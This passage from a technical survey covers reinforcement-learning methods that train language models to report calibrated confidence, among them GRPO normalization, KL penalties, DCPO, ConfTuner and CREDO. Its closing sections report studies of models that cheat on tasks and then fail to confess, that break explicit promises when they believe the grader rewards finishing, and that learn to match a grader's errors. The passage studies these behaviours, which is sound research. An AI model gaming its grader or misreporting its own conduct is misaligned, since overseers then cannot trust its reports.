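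The full agents differed by 0.105, compared with 0.074 in this test. Ye and colleagues gave unusable output the worst possible loss in the main evaluation but replaced it with equal probabilities in this test, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

Training on reporting alone can make search worse. Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with an earlier method, OpenForecaster, which supplies a fixed set of articles and rewards both the answer and the confidence. When they let the trained model search for itself, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, and its Brier loss rose to 0.765. Its reward had never depended on finding information, so no value of β could have encouraged it to search.

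One version of AlphaBet could write notes in a notebook for its later forecasts of the same event, but it did slightly worse, at 0.630. A similar gap in the reward may explain why. Each forecast earned only its own score, so the agent got no reward for useful notes when it wrote them.

### Normalization with many outcomes

Ye and colleagues extend Bereket and Leskovec's formula to events with any number of outcomes. In effect, GRPO divides each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of the group's rewards when that outcome happens, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

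Suppose the evidence supports probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three candidates, and the deviations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Training then moves the report towards 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. If the deviations are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 instead, the target is 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, which is less confident than the evidence supports. The target matches the evidence only when the deviations are equal. The forecast becomes more extreme whenever more likely outcomes have smaller deviations.

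The proof assumes large groups whose members have all read the same evidence. AlphaBet's groups had 16 members, and each did its own search, so the formula doesn't describe the whole agent exactly. Ye and colleagues therefore also ran the comparison directly, training with and without the division under two scoring rules. These are the results after 39 training steps:

| Scoring rule in training | Divided by deviation? | Brier loss | Logarithmic score | Unusable forecasts, of 3,188 |
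|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

(A lower Brier loss and a higher logarithmic score are better.)

With the division, the trained models were no better than the untrained one, whose Brier loss was 0.731. Under the Brier reward, about half of the 0.09 difference comes from the 121 unusable forecasts, each counted as a loss of 2. Under the logarithmic reward, unusable forecasts were about equally rare in both runs, so nearly all of the difference comes from the probabilities themselves.

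The models trained with the division were overconfident, and most of their extra loss came from miscalibration rather than a weaker ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Accuracy didn't differ significantly. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence both in this experiment and in Bereket and Leskovec's.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

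Even without the division, β isn't meaningful on its own, because Adam, the algorithm that trained both the X-ray networks and AlphaBet, cancels most of the effect of multiplying every reward by ten. For β to matter, the objective needs another term to weigh against the reward. Often this is a KL penalty, which grows as the model's behaviour moves away from what it was at the start of training. Developers use it to keep a model from losing its general abilities or producing odd text.

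The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty is τ times the average of ln(π/π₀) over the trained model's outputs. Here π is the probability that the trained model produces an output, π₀ is the probability that the starting model produces it, and τ sets the penalty's strength. For example, if training raises an output's probability from 1% to 100%, the penalty is τ ln 100, or about 4.6τ.

Training that maximises the average reward minus this penalty has an exact solution:

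**π ∝ π₀ · e^(R/τ)**

Each output's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

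Now suppose the output is a report r, the model starts with no preference among reports, and the reward is a quadratic score. The expected reward falls by β(r − p)² as the report moves away from the belief, so the solution is

π(r) ∝ e^(−β(r − p)²/τ)

This is a bell curve centred on p, with a standard deviation of

**√(τ/(2β))**

as long as p isn't close to 0 or 1. When β/τ = 50, the standard deviation is 0.1. A model with a belief of 0.6 would then report anything from 0.5 to 0.7 about two-thirds of the time, and something further away the rest of the time. Properness still puts the most likely report at the belief, but only the ratio β/τ determines how often the model gets close to it.

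Averaging many reports would cancel this noise in the middle of the range but not near the ends. With a belief of 0.95 and β/τ = 50, the reports average about 0.90 because they can't go above 1.

Real models don't start with a flat distribution. As an earlier section described, several of them rarely state a confidence below 50% before training. Suppose a model's starting reports form a bell curve around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its belief about a question is 0.6. The KL penalty then holds the average report between the two:

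| β/τ | Spread of reports, flat start | Average report for a belief of 0.6, starting around 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

The KL penalty can make the model's reported probabilities more variable and pull them towards those the reference model tended to give. A larger β or a smaller τ reduces both problems.

The KL penalty applies to the model's reasoning as well as to the final number, so β also affects how the model reasons. Suppose the starting model double-checks its conclusion in 1% of its responses, and a check would move its belief from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1. As in the first section, the check is worth 0.16β. All else equal, under the solution above, the share of responses with a check rises to about 5% when β/τ = 10, and to 97% when β/τ = 50. Checking takes no effort in this example, so the model rarely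 checks at the lower ratio only because the penalty discourages changes from its starting behaviour.

### The same formula in a theory of attention

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) derives the same kind of formula from a different starting point. It models a person who can study the options before choosing but incurs a penalty for studying, based on Shannon entropy as in the 2κ limit. The person's choices then follow a version of the logit model, a standard formula for choices with some randomness. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to the average probability of choosing it times e^(payoff/κ).

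The attention cost κ takes the place of τ. If the options are reports with payoff −β(r − p)², and all reports are equally common on average, then the spread of reports around p is √(κ/(2β)). An inattentive person's reports could therefore be as scattered as those of an attentive model trained with a KL penalty.

The causes differ, though. The person's reports scatter because they haven't fully worked out what the evidence supports. The model may have computed p perfectly and still give scattered reports because the KL penalty keeps it near its starting behaviour. The defaults also differ. A person's average choices reflect their prior beliefs and adjust when the payoffs change, whereas π₀ is fixed before training. Someone who sees only the scatter can't tell how much of it comes from poor inference, much as with the "pseudo-cost" in the X-ray experiments.

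### When a run uses both

GRPO's division also changes how the KL penalty works. Raising β leaves the advantages unchanged, and the penalty is a separate term, so a larger β no longer strengthens the scoring rule relative to the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that in large groups the division acts like multiplying the penalty's coefficient, τ, by the standard deviation of the rewards. As a model's outputs become more alike, that deviation shrinks and the penalty weakens.

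They also show that GRPO's usual penalty behaves like the KL divergence with the two models' roles swapped, so the bell-curve formula doesn't directly apply to it.

Vojnovic and Yun's formula for a choice between two answers shows how large the combined effect can be. Suppose the answers earn rewards of 1 and 0.99, the starting model is equally likely to give either, and τ = 0.04, which they cite as the default in a popular training library. With an ordinary KL penalty and no division, the trained model gives the better answer 56% of the time. Under GRPO with large groups, it gives the better answer more than 99.9% of the time, and would do so equally often if the rewards were 1 and 0.

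A small KL penalty didn't protect calibration in the CRISPR experiment, where τ was 0.001 and the normalized run still became badly overconfident. Ye and colleagues set τ to zero for AlphaBet, which avoids the blurring but means that β is weighed against little except the deductions for badly formatted output. A tenfold increase in β would probably have changed AlphaBet's forecasts very little. In a run with τ = 0.04 and no division, the same increase would reduce the spread of reports from 0.14 to 0.045.

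## Training the confidence report separately from the reasoning

RLCR gives each response one reward, and training applies it to every token in both the reasoning and the stated confidence. If a model solves a problem but reports only 20% confidence, the response earns 0.36 instead of 1, so the correct reasoning gets less credit because of the number written after it. Developers can avoid this by rewarding the reasoning only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration.

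### Two rewards for one response

Ma and colleagues do this with Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which they presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. It works as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses to a question. Each contains reasoning and an answer, then a marker, then a confidence r.
2. A program checks the answers. Each response earns a reasoning reward of 1 or 0, and a separate confidence reward of −|r − T|, where T is a target.
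3. GRPO's usual calculation turns each kind of reward into its own set of advantages.
4. A mask applies the reasoning advantage only to tokens before the marker, and the confidence advantage only to tokens after it.

The target T is halfway between the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the eight responses that were right. If five of the eight are right, a right response has a target of 0.81 and a wrong one has a target of 0.31. Including the share is meant to reduce noise. When a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, a single result always differs from that rate by 0.5, while the success rate of eight attempts typically differs from it by 0.18.

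DCPO doesn't apply the confidence reward to the tokens that produce the answer, so that reward can't teach a model to give deliberately wrong answers, however large it is. A developer therefore no longer needs to limit the calibration weight k to prevent such answers.

### A conflict during training

Ma and colleagues argue that joint training loses accuracy because the update that reduces an overconfident model's calibration error also makes it less accurate. A model is overconfident on a question when its average confidence across responses, r̄, is higher than a, the chance that a response is right. Their proof uses the natural gradient, which changes each response's probability in proportion to how far its reward is above or below average, provided the model can adjust every response's probability freely. Rewarding a quantity f then changes the average of any other quantity g at the rate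 Cov(f, g), their covariance across responses.

The proof makes two assumptions:

- The model is overconfident, so r̄ is above a.
- Confidence rises with correctness, so Cov(r, y) is positive.

Let ℓ be a loss that grows with the gap between r̄ and a, and let ℓ′ be its slope in r̄, which is positive for an overconfident model. Reducing the loss by lowering r̄ amounts to giving each response a reward of −ℓ′r. Accuracy then changes at the rate

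**−ℓ′ · Cov(r, y)**

which is negative. Average confidence falls when confident responses become rarer, and those are more often the right ones.

For example, suppose 60% of responses are right, and the model reports confidence of 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong. Average confidence is 0.91 and the covariance is 0.024. With a squared loss, ℓ′ is 0.62, so accuracy falls at a rate of 0.015.

This conflict is compatible with the theorem that RLCR's two aims share an optimum, because the theorem compares finished strategies for a model with given beliefs, whereas the conflict concerns the direction of a single update. When average confidence equals accuracy, ℓ′ is zero and the conflict disappears. But a run that stops after 120 steps, as these did, may not reach that point.

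The proof has a gap, however. It treats accuracy as fixed when it works out how to reduce the calibration error, although an overconfident model can also reduce the error by getting more answers right. If the loss is the squared gap and both routes count, accuracy changes at the rate

ℓ′ · [a(1 − a) − Cov(r, y)]

which is +0.13 in the example. It can never be negative, because the covariance is a(1 − a) times the difference between average confidence in right and wrong answers, and that difference is at most 1.

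RLCR's calibration term also affects the incentive to answer correctly. In the example, it deducts 0.0025 from a right answer and 0.72 from a wrong one, which strengthens that incentive. It weakens the incentive only when confidence is low. If the model reports 0.3 when right and 0.2 when wrong, the deductions are 0.49 and 0.04, so a right answer earns only 0.55 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 more without the calibration term. RLCR's weak incentive on hard questions is therefore a more likely cause of lost accuracy than the conflict in the proof.

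### Results on Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged its results over five tests. Fan and colleagues later ran the same comparison on seven tests, with three training runs per method.

| Training | Accuracy, Ma and colleagues | ECE | Accuracy, Fan and colleagues | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 | 43.9% | 0.472 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 70.6% | 0.199 |
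| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 68.2% | 0.159 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 72.2% | 0.217 |

Ma and colleagues' GRPO model scored 60.4% when they didn't ask it for a confidence, so DCPO was about as accurate as ordinary training. DCPO was also 4.3 points more accurate than RLCR. ECE fell from 0.435 in the untrained model to 0.128 with DCPO, and RLCR achieved nearly all of that reduction.

In the second study, DCPO was again more accurate than RLCR, by 4.0 points, but it was no longer better calibrated. Its ECE was higher than RLCR's on mathematics and about twice as high on programming tasks (0.153 against 0.075), though it was 2.3 points more accurate on the programming tasks. Together, the two studies provide stronger evidence that separation protects accuracy than that it improves calibration.

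### Why other experiments lost less accuracy

Damani and colleagues' RLCR models lost less than a point of accuracy on mathematics and on HotpotQA with all the evidence present. Tan and colleagues used the same equal weighting to train Qwen2.5-3B, which lost at most about two points.

Part of the difference may come from harder tests. On MATH-500, the easiest of Ma and colleagues' five tests, RLCR and DCPO both scored 90.2%. RLCR scored 32.8% on AIME 2024 and 24.1% on AIME 2025, while DCPO scored 41.6% and 28.3%. Each AIME has only 30 problems but counts as much in the average as MATH-500 with its 500, so the 60 AIME problems account for 2.6 points of the 4.3-point difference in the average. This pattern fits RLCR's weaker incentive on hard questions, although scores on such small tests are noisy.

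*The Confidence Dichotomy*, a 2026 study of AI agents that use tools, points to a related weakness in RLCR. Right and wrong answers get the same reward when reported with 0% confidence, so the study suggests that learning may depend heavily on the training data. It tries a calibration weight of 1/3, which guarantees a right answer a reward of at least 0.67.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also matter. Tan and colleagues trained without it, while both Qwen3-8B comparisons used standard GRPO. When every answer in a group is right, the division enlarges small differences in the calibration term. RLCR then strengthens or weakens correct reasoning according to the confidence stated after it. DCPO avoids this because the reasoning rewards in such a group are all equal and produce no update. Running RLCR with and without the division on the same data would show how much it contributes.

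The prompts also differed. Ma and colleagues' RLCR model stated its confidence immediately after its answer, whereas Damani and colleagues' model first analysed what might be wrong. Fan and colleagues found that removing such an analysis from their own method, described below, lowered accuracy on mathematics from 75.3% to 70.9% in a single training run.

### What DCPO's confidence reward asks for

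Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. If the target were only the response's own result, a reward of −|r − y| would give the same incentives as the improper linear score from the first section, and the best report would be 1 for any belief above 0.5.

Including the group's success rate softens this but doesn't make honesty optimal. In a large group where 80% of responses are right, the target is 0.9 for a right response and 0.4 for a wrong one. Under absolute error, the best report is whichever target is more likely, so beliefs of 0.6 and 0.95 both lead to a report of 0.9. A model that can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones has a belief of 0.8 and also scores best by reporting 0.9. This overconfidence could be one reason DCPO did worse on ECE in the second study. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training gives calibrated reports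 on average, but their proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule.

Squared error fixes only part of the problem. Fan and colleagues show that with this mixed target and eight responses, the best report is

r = 0.5625p + 0.4375a

where p is the belief about this particular response and a is the model's success rate on the question. If the model usually solves a problem half the time but has good reason to be 90% sure of this attempt, it should report 0.73. The group rate therefore makes the target less noisy but shades the report toward the model's usual success rate.

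Ma and colleagues' own tests show the tradeoff:

| Target for the confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Own result only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Half own result, half group rate | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Group rate only | 60.5% | 0.209 |

### Training the number without sampling it

DCPO still learns from the confidence the model happens to state, so it gets no information about numbers the model never tries. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid this with ordinary supervised training. When the model is about to state its confidence, it assigns a probability qᵢ to each number i from 0 to 100. ConfTuner's loss is the average Brier loss over all of them:

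Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its chance of being right. Every possible number contributes to every update, although rare ones still contribute little. Training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took four minutes on four graphics processors. The averages below cover five datasets, four of them outside the training data. (Two of the models used a scale of 0 to 9 instead of 0 to 100.)

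| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 59.7% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 56.7% | 56.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 53.9% | 53.3% |

Calibration improved for all three, but Qwen remained badly overconfident.

Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, combines this kind of training with RL. It reserves two tokens in the model's vocabulary and defines the confidence as the probability of one relative to the other. A squared loss trains that probability directly, while the correctness reward trains the reasoning. CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose result differs most from the stated confidence, such as confident mistakes. In one run on mathematics, accuracy was 75.3% and ECE was 0.094.

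They also varied the weight on the calibration loss from 0.01 to 0.1. Every value in that range restored calibration, while a weight of zero left the model poorly calibrated. So when the loss acts directly on the report, including it seems to matter much more than its exact weight.

### When the answer is also the report

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues) studies tasks where a model reasons and then picks one option, such as "safe" or "unsafe". It uses the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. Before training, that probability was above 99% in at least 94% of the sampled responses, so RL had almost no moderate values to reward.

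To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that supported a different option, taken from another question. The model switched to that option at least 92% of the time, still with near-certainty. The probability of the final token therefore measured how clearly the reasoning pointed to an option, not how likely that option was to be right.

One method applies GRPO to the reasoning and a separate loss to the final token. After a right answer, the loss pushes the chosen option's probability toward 1. After a wrong answer, it pushes all the options toward equal probability. Across three models and four datasets, expected calibration error fell in all 12 comparisons with GRPO, by about 0.05 on average. Accuracy rose 0.3 points on average, although it fell 2.7 points in the worst case.

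This loss builds in some overconfidence. With K options, the best report for a belief of p is

r = p + (1 − p)/K

so with two options, a belief of 0.7 leads to a report of 0.85. On the content-moderation dataset used for training, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 88.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.071. The formula alone would produce an average overstatement of 0.058, so most of that error could come from the loss itself.

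Yaldiz and colleagues chose equal probabilities to keep the final token from contradicting the reasoning. A proper scoring rule would push the probability of a confident wrong answer below that of the other options, which could make the model choose one of them instead. Reporting confidence as a separate number after the answer avoids this problem.

### Confessions in prose

OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025) applies the same separation to written reports. After GPT-5 Thinking gives its main answer, it receives a further request to report where it fell short of its instructions. A grader rewards this confession only for honesty, and that reward does not affect the reward for the main answer. The model can therefore admit to cheating without losing the reward it earned by cheating.

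In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how honestly it confessed. OpenAI reports that training made confessions only modestly more honest, so the untrained model already admitted much of what it did.

A confession is harder to grade than a confidence number in DCPO because the grader has to judge whether the account is complete, whereas a program can compare the number with a known answer. The confession method assumes that admitting a fault is easier for the model than inventing a convincing cover story.

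### Effects through shared weights

A mask controls which tokens a reward applies to, but the same network weights produce the reasoning and the report, so an update to the report can change later answers. ConfTuner's loss applied only to the confidence token for Qwen and Ministral, yet their accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge reasoning questions, fell by 3.2 and 5.7 points respectively. Ministral's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, rose by 5.4 points. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of targets, accuracy varied by about two points even though the reward for reasoning stayed the same.

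Some of these effects are useful. In CREDO, the model answers first and then analyzes what might be wrong, so the analysis can't improve that answer. But when Fan and colleagues stopped rewarding the analysis for calibration, accuracy fell on mathematics and programming. Learning to look for mistakes may have improved the model's later solutions.

A developer can guarantee that the answers don't change by freezing the model and training a small classifier on its internal activations. Li and colleagues did this with Llama, and the better of two classifiers had an average ECE of 0.131, compared with 0.108 for ConfTuner. A developer can also have a second model rate the answers. When Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers, Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own ratings.

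Separation also removes the incentive RLCR gives a model to check answers it won't change. Under DCPO, a check during the reasoning earns no reward unless it improves the answer. A developer who wants such checks can put them after the answer, as CREDO does, and reward them for calibration.

### Calibrated to the grader

Rewarding the confidence report separately doesn't correct grading errors. As in the earlier example of an unreliable grader, if 10% of marks are wrong at random, a model with a belief of 0.9 still maximizes its expected reward by reporting 0.82. A stronger reward only brings the report closer to 0.82, and the model would look perfectly calibrated on a test that uses the same grader.

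One-sided grading errors shift the best report in one direction. If the grader rejects 10% of right answers, perhaps because of unusual wording, but never accepts a wrong one, the best report for a belief of 0.9 is 0.81. If it accepts 10% of wrong answers but never rejects a right one, the best report is 0.91 for a belief of 0.9 and 0.37 for a belief of 0.3. Tan and colleagues list this kind of noise as a limitation of their work. It could also affect ConfTuner, which used GPT-4o to mark answers on two of its datasets, including the one it trained on.

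Grader errors are worse when the model can predict them. Suppose a model estimates that its answer has a 10% chance of being right but an 80% chance of being marked correct. Any proper scoring rule applied to the grader's marks then makes 0.8 the best report. With separate rewards, the correctness reward also comes from the grader, so training rewards the model for giving such answers as well as for reporting high confidence in them.

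Experiments can partly answer whether RL teaches models to follow the grader in this way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

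| Stage of RL | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions also favored the grader's preferred style more, though the increase varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other groups' preferences, the results changed little during training. The experiment involved promises and coding style rather than stated probabilities.

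Højmark and colleagues note that a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. For confidence reports, a developer could have experts re-mark a sample of answers to find cases where the grader is wrong. If the model's confidence matches the training grader's marks on the answers that the experts mark differently, the model has learned to predict the grader's marks instead of whether the answers are correct.
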